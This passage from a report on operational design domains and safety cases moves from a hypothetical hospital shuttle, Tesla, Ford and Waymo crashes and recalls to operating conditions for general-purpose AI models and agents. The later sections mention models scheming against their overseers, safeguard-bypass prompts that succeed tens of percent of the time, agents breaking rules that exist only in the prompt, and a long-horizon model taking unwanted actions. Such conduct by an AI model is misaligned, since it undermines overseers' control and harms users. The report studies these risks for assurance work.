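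An instruction makes a person responsible for keeping the condition true. It suits conditions the shuttle cannot sense or control, such as the height of the hedge. The head gardener can see whether the hedge is too tall, has weeks to act, and leaves an inspection record that someone else can check. An instruction is much less credible when the person must watch a machine that nearly always works and step in within seconds.

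| Shuttle's condition | Enforcement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current route map | Lock at the depot | Builders may move a kerb before anyone updates the map |
| Rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour | Monitor (the gauge) and a stop | The two-minute average reacts slowly |
| Hedge no higher than 70 cm | Instruction, with inspection records | The gardening contract may end |
| Ambulance drivers know the shuttle will not pull over | Instruction, with a briefing | A driver may forget |

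Instructions cost the least, so a developer may be tempted to use one where a lock would work better.

### The limits in Tesla's manual

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers within a lane and controls the car's speed. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot was in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, when it hit a semitrailer crossing the road.

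The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The road near Williston had junctions and private driveways. The NTSB, the safety board that also investigated the Tempe crash, found that Autopilot's software had "no hard constraint concerning road classification". Tesla could have added one, because the car already used GPS, commercial road data and its camera to identify the type of road. Tesla had also built in limits based on seat belt use and speed.

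The driver also did not follow the manual's other main instruction, to keep both hands on the wheel. The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB concluded that the driver either did not know what the manual said or did not heed it.

In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that makers of Level 2 driving systems add safeguards that limit use of the systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so neither the manufacturers nor NHTSA had to comply.

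Neither Tesla nor NHTSA had done what the NTSB asked by March 2019, when another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 34 roads and driveways met the highway within a five-mile stretch around the crash. The driver had switched on the steering function 9.9 seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. It gave no warning because, at 69 mph, the first warning came only after about 25 seconds without hands detected, or nearly half a mile.

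The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It also found that Tesla contributed by failing to limit where Autopilot worked, and that NHTSA contributed by failing to develop a method of checking for such limits. NHTSA had replied that it had no plans to develop one and would act if it found a defect.

Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. On this view, Autopilot is also safe on undivided roads as long as the driver stays attentive. This is coherent, because an attentive driver can recognise a junction as well as a map-based check can. But it makes safety depend on the driver's attention, which the car checked badly, instead of the type of road, which the car can check. NTSB investigators looked at four Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019 and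 found a disengaged driver in each. Four crashes cannot show how often drivers stop paying attention, but the NTSB also cites older research in which people did poorly at tasks that require passive vigilance.

A lock based on the type of road would not have prevented all four crashes. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, Autopilot was following a car on a major highway when it steered into the gore, the marked wedge of road between a lane and an exit. Paint on the lane lines had worn away, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane. A lock that relies on a map would not detect worn paint. The car would have needed a monitor that detected when it had lost the lane, and after the crash Tesla added an immediate hands-on-wheel alert for some such cases.

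### Autopilot since the recommendation

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million cars. In a passage that NHTSA quoted, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, according to the news site Teslarati, added checks on drivers who use the steering function outside controlled-access highways and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were in charge. The update strengthened the instruction to drivers but did not prevent them from switching the function on outside those highways.

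NHTSA soon questioned whether the update worked. Updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), but that number means little without the distance they had driven. NHTSA's own test is better evidence, because the agency could not find any difference in when the old and updated software began warning the driver with the camera obscured.

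By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). There has been less progress on the 2017 request for a real limit. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks a related recommendation as closed in September 2024. It does not mark as closed the recommendation to manufacturers or the one that asked NHTSA to verify their safeguards.

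Ford's BlueCruise comes closer to what the NTSB asked for, because it allows hands-free driving only on mapped roads that Ford calls Blue Zones. It also tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, so it does not have to rely on steering-wheel force alone. But in 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing its driver.

The Ford's gaze record, which the NTSB obtained, shows that in the last five seconds before the crash the driver looked at the road ahead for at most 0.4 seconds and otherwise mostly at the navigation screen. The monitor still rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence. Its first alert comes after five continuous seconds of looking away, and no glance at the screen lasted more than 1.6 seconds. The lock on road type kept the system on permitted roads, but the system also depended on an attentive driver,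 and what the monitor measured was a poor proxy for attention. The NTSB has since called for federal guidelines on Level 2 systems that address their known limitations, including a maximum operating speed.

### What a monitor catches

The shuttle has no driver on board, so it depends more heavily on its monitor. Suppose that 5% of trips leave the stated conditions, that the monitor catches 95% of those exits, and that it also raises a false alarm on 2% of the trips that stay inside. Every alarm stops the trip. Out of 10,000 trips, the results are:

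| | Alarm, trip stopped | No alarm, trip continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the conditions | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Stays inside | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

About 71% of the alarms are correct (475 of 665). The service stops 6.7% of its trips, or 13 a day. Another 0.25%, or one every two days, run outside the conditions without anyone noticing.

The earlier calculation of trips that slip outside used failure rates of 1 in 10,000 inside the conditions and 1 in 100 outside, and gave about six failures per 10,000 trips. If stopped trips count as safe, the monitor reduces this to

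9,310 × 1/10,000 + 25 × 1/100 ≈ 1.2

per 10,000 trips. That is a large improvement, but the developer claims fewer than one. The 9,310 good trips already account for 0.93 failures, which leaves 0.07 for the trips that the monitor misses. It can therefore miss only about seven exits in 500, so it has to catch about 98.6% of them.

False alarms make this figure look better than it should. Each one stops a trip that might have failed, and the stopped trip counts as safe, so a developer could approach the target by stopping good trips at random. If only the 9,335 trips that continue count, the failure rate is about 1.3 per 10,000. Even a perfect monitor would lower it only to exactly 1 per 10,000, the rate inside the conditions.

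A safer shuttle would help more than a better monitor. If the failure rate inside the conditions were 0.5 per 10,000, as it is for the shuttle within its rain limit, the total with the same monitor would be about 0.7 per 10,000. If a developer only just meets the target inside the conditions, any ODD exits would push the total above it.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often the shuttle leaves its operating conditions. In a dry month, it might leave them on only 0.5% of trips. The monitor would then raise about 48 true alarms and 199 false ones per 10,000 trips, so four in five would be false. A remote worker who learned this might start sending shuttles on without looking at the gauge. The developer should therefore add a lock to the monitor that prevents anyone from dismissing an alarm until the reading is back in range.

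### Catching more exits

To raise detection above 98.6%, the developer could add a second monitor. If it catches 80% of the exits that the first one misses, only five exits in 500 go undetected, and the failure rate is just under 1 per 10,000 trips. But if it also has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the service stops 8.7% of its trips instead of 6.7%.

That calculation works only if the second monitor can catch what the first one misses. Two cameras behind the same dirty window would probably fail together. NHTSA (2026) found a similar weakness in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still needs a supervising driver. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that common conditions such as glare or dust had impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so poor visibility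 had disabled both the driving software and the warning meant to report the problem. NHTSA has extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

The shuttle's rain gauge avoids this problem because it does not depend on the shuttle's cameras. But it measures rain at the depot, and the shuttle may be 2 km away.

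The developer also has to measure the detection rate. The trip log omits any exits the monitor misses, so somebody has to compare it with a separate record, such as rainfall from a second gauge at the far end of the route. By the rule of three, about 220 consecutive exits without a miss would give 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 98.6% of exits. The shuttle has about ten exits a day, so this could take as little as 22 days. But 220 exits in one long storm would provide little evidence about how well the monitor detects ice or a slow video link, so the count needs to include each kind of exit the monitor is supposed to catch.

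### What happens after an alarm

Counting stopped trips as safe understates the risk, because the shuttle needs time to stop. The gauge averages rainfall over two minutes, so it can take that long to register a change. If the next safe stopping place is 300 m away, the shuttle needs almost another minute to reach it at 20 km/h. The two delays add up to about three minutes, a sixth of an 18-minute trip. If the risk builds up evenly along the route, a trip that the monitor catches has a sixth of the failure risk of a whole trip outside the conditions, or about 1 in 600. The 475 caught trips then add about 0.8 failures per 10,000 trips, which brings the total to about 2.

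On these figures, the delay causes three times as many failures as the missed exits, so the developer would gain more from a quicker response than from a second monitor. The shuttle could slow to walking pace at the first high reading from the gauge, then stop if the two-minute average was also high.

A fallback also has to suit the reason for using it. Stopping is sensible in heavy rain, but a shuttle that stops in rising water or just past a blind bend creates a new hazard. The developer should mark suitable stopping places on the route map and test whether the shuttle can reach one from every point on the route. The developer also has to plan for many shuttles stopping at once, as Waymo's cars did in the 2025 power cut.

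Handing over to a person is the weakest fallback when time is short. The NTSB cites NHTSA's finding that in most crash events a driver has less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. The shuttle's remote worker needs two minutes for each request, so the shuttle has to stop by itself. The remote worker then decides when it may set off again, since that decision is not urgent.

### Narrowing the conditions

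If enforcement fails or a condition proves too permissive, the developer can narrow the ODD. Waymo did this repeatedly in 2026, and its filings with NHTSA describe how.

| Recall | Vehicles | What some of the cars did | Immediate restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, spring | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Tighter weather limits and changes to the maps |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Limits on freeway driving, twice |
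| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway trips anywhere in the US |

The flood recall began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The monitor had worked, but the car responded wrongly to what it detected.

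On the same day, Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" for the whole fleet. It used weather controls and new maps to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA's acknowledgement included a request for an amended report describing that remedy.

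This was a good use of narrowing. Waymo restricted the operational design domain after one event without passengers, and did not have to understand the fault first. It could act within hours because it owns every car and controls where each may go. A manufacturer that has sold its cars has to get an update to the owners and persuade them to accept losing a feature.

A quick restriction usually excludes far more than the hazard. Suppose a shuttle's route has a dip that floods on 0.2% of trips. The shuttle cannot measure the depth of water, so the developer closes the dip whenever more than 10 mm of rain has fallen in the past six hours, which is true on 4% of trips. The service loses eight trips on an average day, but only one in 20 of those would have met water. A depth sensor in the dip could bring back the other 19, so the developer has reason to treat the wide restriction as temporary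 and keep working on the fix.

Some patients still make the trip when the shuttle stops. They may walk to the clinic in the rain or ask a relative to drive them, and both carry some risk. The developer can estimate this risk only if the hospital records what people do when the shuttle is not running.

### The freeway recalls

Widening the conditions again can expose a system to situations it handles badly, as happened with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones. Waymo began offering freeway trips in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them.

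On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to the software either failing to recognise the construction zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction.

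The restriction inconvenienced passengers because freeways are the natural route for some of Waymo's longer trips, such as those between San Francisco and San Jose. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported the pause in May.

The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it in the state. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

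Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. It provides more than half a million trips a week, so a fault that occurs once in a million trips will appear about every two weeks. A handful of incidents is therefore compatible with a very low rate per trip. But the people at risk are construction workers on foot, and an average over all trips does not show the risk to them, just as the shuttle's average could obscure the risk to wheelchair users. Waymo's June filing counts the times its cars entered construction zones but not the times they handled one correctly, so readers cannot calculate the error rate.

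The kind of closure also affects which enforcement can work. Road agencies know about planned construction in advance, so Waymo can lock its cars out of those stretches by closing them on its maps. In one of the autumn events, police were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them on the shoulder. No map will include a rolling roadblock, so the car has to recognise it on the spot.

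### Evidence before widening

A developer can narrow an ODD on a suspicion, but widening it exposes people to conditions in which the developer has less evidence, so widening should take longer. California's approval process does make widening take longer, though the extra time does not necessarily produce more evidence. The DMV approved an expanded ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, approved the matching passenger safety plan nearly nine months later, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

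Before it opened freeways to the public, Waymo had driven "millions of miles" on them with employees and guests, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, and had also used closed courses and simulation. But a developer that wants to add a rare condition has to count encounters with that condition rather than miles. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 2,000 miles. Three million miles would then include 1,500 closed lanes, and even a perfect record would rule out only error rates above 0.2%. A fleet that passes 1,000 closed lanes a week could still drive into two of them.

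Suppose the developer wants to raise the hospital's rain limit from 2.5 to 4 mm an hour. This would restore ten of the 20 trips the service now loses each day. To show that the new trips have fewer than one failure per 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 of them without a failure, which would take about eight years at ten a day.

It could instead support only the overall claim. The 180 trips a day within the present limit have 0.5 failures per 10,000, so the average over all 190 stays below 1 per 10,000 as long as the new trips have fewer than 10 per 10,000. Showing that takes 3,000 trips without a failure, or 300 days. But the average would then hide the higher risk in the new band of rain, where a passenger could face 20 times the risk of one in lighter rain. A better plan combines fewer trips with other evidence, such as braking tests on a soaked road and sensor tests under artificial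 rain.

Wherever the evidence comes from, the developer should meet these requirements before it widens the ODD:

- It knows what caused the problem that led to any earlier restriction, and has tested the fix in that situation.
- It has tested the monitor and the fallback at the new limit. A monitor that works at 2.5 mm an hour may react too late at 4.
- The remote worker can handle the extra requests on a bad day.
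- The first trips in the new conditions carry no patients and run at reduced speed, with a trained attendant who can brake.
- Somebody who does not gain from the extra trips has agreed to the change.

An attendant alone is weak protection, since the only operator in Uber's car in Tempe was watching a television show. Reducing a vehicle's speed adds protection that does not depend on anyone's attention.

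*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a way to keep the tests and the monitor consistent. The team at the German Aerospace Center is building an aviation tool that stores the ODD in ASAM's OpenODD format. The tool generates test scenarios inside the ODD and at its edges, and the same ODD is the basis for an in-flight monitor. When engineers widen a limit, the tests and the monitor should both change with it. An error in the shared description would also affect both, so a test could not expose it. The project is at an early stage and has not yet shown that the approach catches more exits from the ODD.

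### When to reopen the safety case

A developer should decide in advance which events will make it look at the whole argument again, because afterwards there will always be a reason to treat an event as a one-off. Some of these events are obvious, such as an injury. Others are easier to dismiss:

- A failure inside the stated conditions. Either the failure rate is higher than the developer thought or a condition is missing.
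- An ODD exit that the monitor missed, even if nothing went wrong.
- A correct action that still led to harm. In one collision a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo recalled its fleet to improve how the cars respond to people directing traffic.
- A change in the surroundings or the amount of use, such as a new hospital wing or twice as many shuttles.
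- A problem that returns after a fix.

A problem that returns after a fix deserves the most attention, because it means the developer misunderstood the cause or did not test the fix well enough. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the cars, and most of the violations had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times. In such a case the developer should not only update the software again but also narrow the conditions until it can explain why the first fix failed, for instance by keeping cars away from school routes when the buses run.

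The developer can set a threshold for missed exits. If the shuttle's monitor catches 98.6% of the 300 exits in a typical month, it misses about four. Ten or more misses would occur by chance in only about one month in 90. The developer could therefore commit to reopening the safety case after any month with ten or more misses, and to stopping the service at the old limit in the meantime. The conditions table should also name the person who compares the trip log with the second rain gauge each month.

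## Stating conditions for general-purpose models

The shuttle has one job, so its developer can at least ask where and in what weather it will operate. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model doesn't know what its customers will do with it. The hospital could use a single model to book shuttle trips, draft discharge letters and write software for the pharmacy, and the model's developer might never know. It isn't obvious that such a model can have an ODD.

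### The case for an operating envelope

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model's risks without an operational design domain. Most assessments of AI systems look at general properties and ignore where the system will operate. Khlaaf calls evaluating a general-purpose model "intractable" because it has so many possible applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

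Roads and weather are little help in describing a language model, so Khlaaf proposes five other categories:

- Application: the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- Users: everyone with a part in the system, including the people it makes decisions about and the workers who label its training data.
- Vector: the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the source code or the user interface.
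- Protected characteristics: age, disability, race and others on which people suffer discrimination.
- Assets: what the organisation could lose or expose, such as data, money or computing power.

Assessors choose an application, work through combinations of the other categories and enter each hazard in a table. One row in Khlaaf's table covers software that looks for skin cancer.

| Column | Entry |
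|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | Design, in the training of the model |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Somebody uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| Users | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign |
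| Risk index | 2B |

The 2 stands for "critical", the second worst of four severity levels, which includes serious errors that affect many people. The B stands for "probable", the second highest of five frequency levels. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to other research, so the B only illustrates the method.

The mitigations column is blank in this row. One possible mitigation is the condition "use only on skin tones that are common in the training data". It meets the earlier rule for adding a condition, because a doctor can see a patient's skin and refer the patient to a dermatologist. But it would withhold the service from the patients whom the classifier already serves worst. A hospital would do better to insist on more training images, after which the assessors would recalculate the index.

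As the row shows, Khlaaf's taxonomy is better at finding hazards than at setting limits. The application and the users are conditions in the usual sense of an ODD, but race and assets mostly describe who or what could suffer. Even for one application, Khlaaf lists about 16 roles for people, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which make over 36,000 combinations. Assessing them all would take about 1,800 hours at three minutes each. Assessors will skip most of them, so their findings will still depend on their judgement.

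Some evidence suggests that conditions are easier to write for a narrow use. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. It looked for rules that could be checked against an agent's actions, such as "the agent cannot cancel a flight that has already flown". Five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a fixed task set such rules for the agent's work as a whole, compared with none of the 55 for general-purpose agents. Of all 80 benchmarks, 61% stated no requirement of any kind, so the agent had to guess what its testers would count as safe. However, benchmarks show what researchers chose to test, not what is possible. Even when a narrow task makes such rules possible to write, researchers often don't write them, as 20 of the 25 narrow benchmarks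 had none.

### Dangers that ignore the intended use

Some dangers do not depend on a model's intended use. Someone could seek help with a weapon from a model that its safety case describes as an office assistant. Developers of the most capable models therefore test what a model can do, regardless of who the customer is. For example, Google DeepMind has defined "critical capability levels" in biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels may pose heightened risk unless the company adds protection.

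In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this kind of work upstream safety. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

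Downstream engineers may demand fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while upstream testers have reported that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompting succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues observe that this rate looks very far from acceptable, but that nobody can tell without knowing the context. Context does matter, since a 20% success rate is much less serious if only three trained receptionists can type to the model than if anyone with a free account can.

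Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, hold that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. Advice about a biological weapon leads to harm only if the person who receives it is hostile and can get the materials. This is true, but stating an intended use in the ODD, such as "not for weapons research", would not exclude anyone. A developer with millions of users cannot check their motives or their access to laboratories, and has to assume that a few of them are hostile and have laboratory access.

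The developer can control who has access to the model and which safeguards are in place. A safety case for deliberate misuse should state these conditions, which are close to what Buhl and colleagues mean by scope. For accidents, such as a missed cancer, the application matters far more, and the customer usually knows it better than the developer does.

In 2024, AISI listed ODDs (under the name "Observational Design Domains") among the ways to give AI safety cases more structure, but it was not sure how much structure was appropriate. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. That seems right for upstream questions, such as whether a model can help design a pathogen, which no list of conditions can settle. It is less of a reason to leave out the conditions of access. AISI itself wants safety cases to specify the deployment environment, the controls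 and the limits on any red team (the people who try to break those controls). Those limits matter because a red team's failure after ten attempts is weak evidence about users who can try ten thousand times.

### Components without a known use

Car makers already buy parts from suppliers who do not know which vehicle the parts will go into. The standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier assure such a part as a "safety element out of context", based on written assumptions about its use. The car maker then checks that the assumptions hold. The developer of a general-purpose model could in principle supply similar written assumptions with the model, instead of assessing every use or ignoring use altogether.

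McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult to state operating conditions even for a motor, because the supplier has to analyse all the ways customers might use it. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that car makers could install in four ways: one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, one on the rear axle only, or one at each rear wheel only. If a car's only motor, on the rear axle, suddenly stops, the car loses power but should keep going straight. If one of two rear-wheel motors stops, the other may pull the car sideways. Analysing these four arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses.

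The supplier can shorten the work by making narrower assumptions, but then fewer customers can use the part. McDermid and colleagues suggest instead that the model's developer describe the general ways in which the model goes wrong, which they call "deviation classes", such as poor performance on inputs that differ from the training data. Each customer would then turn each class into specific questions. For instance, the maker of a self-driving car moving from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

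They describe the idea as speculative, and nobody has yet written such a list for a large model. But it does give each question to the party that can answer it. The developer has seen the model fail in thousands of tests, and the customer knows which of those failures could hurt somebody. Habli and colleagues structure their safety argument similarly. Their argument about the general-purpose model supports a larger one, which must show that the surrounding system stays safe both inside and outside its defined operating context.

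### What customers get from developers

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider this arrangement from the customer's perspective in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people, for instance in car factories. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for the robots. The first step is to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment.

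| Inside the system, so RobotCorp has to assure it | In the environment, so RobotCorp relies on it |
|---|---|
| The agent as configured, with its surrounding software and its permissions | The Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied |
| Monitoring of the code that the agent writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Changes to the robots that limit the damage from harmful code | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
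| Monitoring for attacks by the agent on other systems | Laws, regulators and the person who makes the decision |

The supplied agent is the source of the new risk, but it is in the right-hand column, as rain is for the shuttle. RobotCorp can choose the agent's permissions and watch its output, but cannot inspect how Google built it. The safety claim covers one version for three months. If RobotCorp moves to a newer Gemini, it has to validate the new agent before letting it add code to the product.

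A company in this position needs to know what it may assume about the part it bought. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier AI developers do not currently give customers component safety cases. The nearest thing was Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against its overseers. That argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. (An outside review found further problems.)

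They want developers to publish "safety application conditions" like those of rail suppliers, along with the model's known failure modes and test results tied to an identified version. Some of this requires no new science, because a developer that has made a safety argument for its own offices already knows which parts of the argument depend on those offices.

### Conditions for a booking agent

An agent's conditions have less to do with its physical surroundings than with what it can reach. Suppose the hospital buys access to a general-purpose model and builds an agent that takes bookings for the shuttle. Its conditions could be:

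| Kind of condition | Entry for the booking agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The booking calendar, the timetable and text messages, but no web browser | The agent's software offers no other tools |
| Permissions | It may book, move or cancel a trip, but needs approval to cancel more than five at once | A check in the booking system |
| Data | Names, phone numbers, appointment times and mobility needs, but no medical records | The agent's database account |
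| Users | Reception staff, and patients with an appointment | A login |
| Oversight | A receptionist on duty sees every change and can stop the agent | The staff roster and a stop button |
| Duration | One request at a time and at most 50 steps | A counter |

Developers can enforce most of these conditions in code, which they cannot do for conditions such as weather. Hong and colleagues analysed 126 requirements for three agents with narrow jobs and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as checking that the name on a ticket matches the user's before cancelling the ticket. Developers often put such rules in the prompt instead, as instructions that the model may not follow. When the rules were only in the prompt, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. One airline agent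 could cancel a flight that had already flown. A language model wrote the rules for one of the three agents, so the 74% is only a rough guide to the share of real companies' requirements that code could enforce.

The remaining rules concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. Developers can sometimes replace one of these with a rule that code can check. For example, "Do not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks" might become "block the compensation tool until the user replies with the word 'compensation'". The new rule is easier to enforce, but it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back". As with the ambulance drivers' training records, the safety case should state both what the developer wanted and the substitute.

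The six entries also interact. An agent that can both read medical records and send messages could leak the records to a stranger, while an agent with only one of these abilities has no obvious way to do so. If the hospital later gives the booking agent access to medical records so that it can arrange trips for dialysis patients, somebody has to reassess its ability to send text messages.

The entry for data can leave assumed conditions unstated. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a trial of an agent that checked new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a badly configured rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. Even a perfect list of the agent's tools and permissions would not have included the condition that names keep their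 accents.

Written procedures are an unreliable source for the entries on permissions. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care units where the procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell a nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. If a developer copies the written rule into an agent's permissions, the agent could delay a drug that a patient needs immediately. It is better to watch the work before setting the permissions, as with the nurses who press the shuttle's emergency stop.

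Duration matters much more for an agent that works through the night than for a chatbot that answers one question. Suppose the booking agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step, independent of the other steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one unwanted action is about 0.5%. If the hospital lets the agent rearrange a whole month of trips in 5,000 steps, the chance is 39%. Dividing the 5,000 steps into 100 short runs would not change that figure. Shorter runs would help only if the receptionist checked the result of each one and caught mistakes before the agent built on them.

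OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem with a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and during limited use by staff it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. Evidence from short runs was therefore not enough to support a claim about long ones, just as the shuttle's dry-weather trips provided little evidence about heavier rain.

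### Two proposals for agents

Two proposals from 2026 would make conditions of this kind more formal. Tuan and Sanyal define an "agent operational envelope" as five items:

⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of actions the agent may take, and Σ is the set of subject areas in which it may reason. Φ is a set of properties that must always hold, Γ is the set of regulations that apply, and Λ is the level of autonomy. In one example, an agent looks for money laundering at a financial company. It may flag a transaction or file a report but not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them. It has the third of four levels of autonomy, so it acts alone within its limits and calls a person when it is unsure. At the lowest level it would only make suggestions, and at the highest it would act and report to people afterwards.

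The agent stays inside its envelope if every step satisfies the first four items. Tuan and Sanyal would test this before deployment with scenarios generated from an ontology, a structured description of an industry and its rules. The agent would then get a certificate for one version of its code and model. They tried generating scenarios this way for 125 regulatory requirements from finance, insurance and health care. The ontology scenarios covered 48% of the requirements, clearly more than the 33% covered by scenarios based on invented user types. They were not clearly better than scenarios from a plain prompt with only the agent's role and industry, which covered 41%, or from a prompt with excerpts from the ontology, which covered 45%. When the team ran the scenarios, the ontology ones caught the fewest planted faults, 40% against 48% to 57%, although with only 25 faults this could be chance.

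The trial compared ways of writing tests, so its results do not show whether an envelope makes an agent safer. They do show how far the method falls short of Tuan and Sanyal's own standard, which is that scenarios should cover at least 95% of the requirements before anyone issues a certificate. The rule for approval is also too loose. An agent passes if it succeeds in 95% of its scenarios overall, so it could fail one scenario in 20 by breaking a property that must always hold and still get its certificate. A hospital should require the agent to pass every scenario that tests such a property.

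*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditions by when they can be checked. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00.

Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the first layer checks whether the person giving the order has the authority to do so and whether the plan follows the rules. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on, for instance. The second layer checks the surroundings against the ODD, which covers the physical space, what the robot can sense, the time and occupancy, who has authority there, and social norms such as privacy. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows travel down a dim corridor at limited speed. It also sets how much autonomy the robot has, which tools it may use and how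 long it may run before a checkpoint. The third layer controls movement from moment to moment and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then the chance that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

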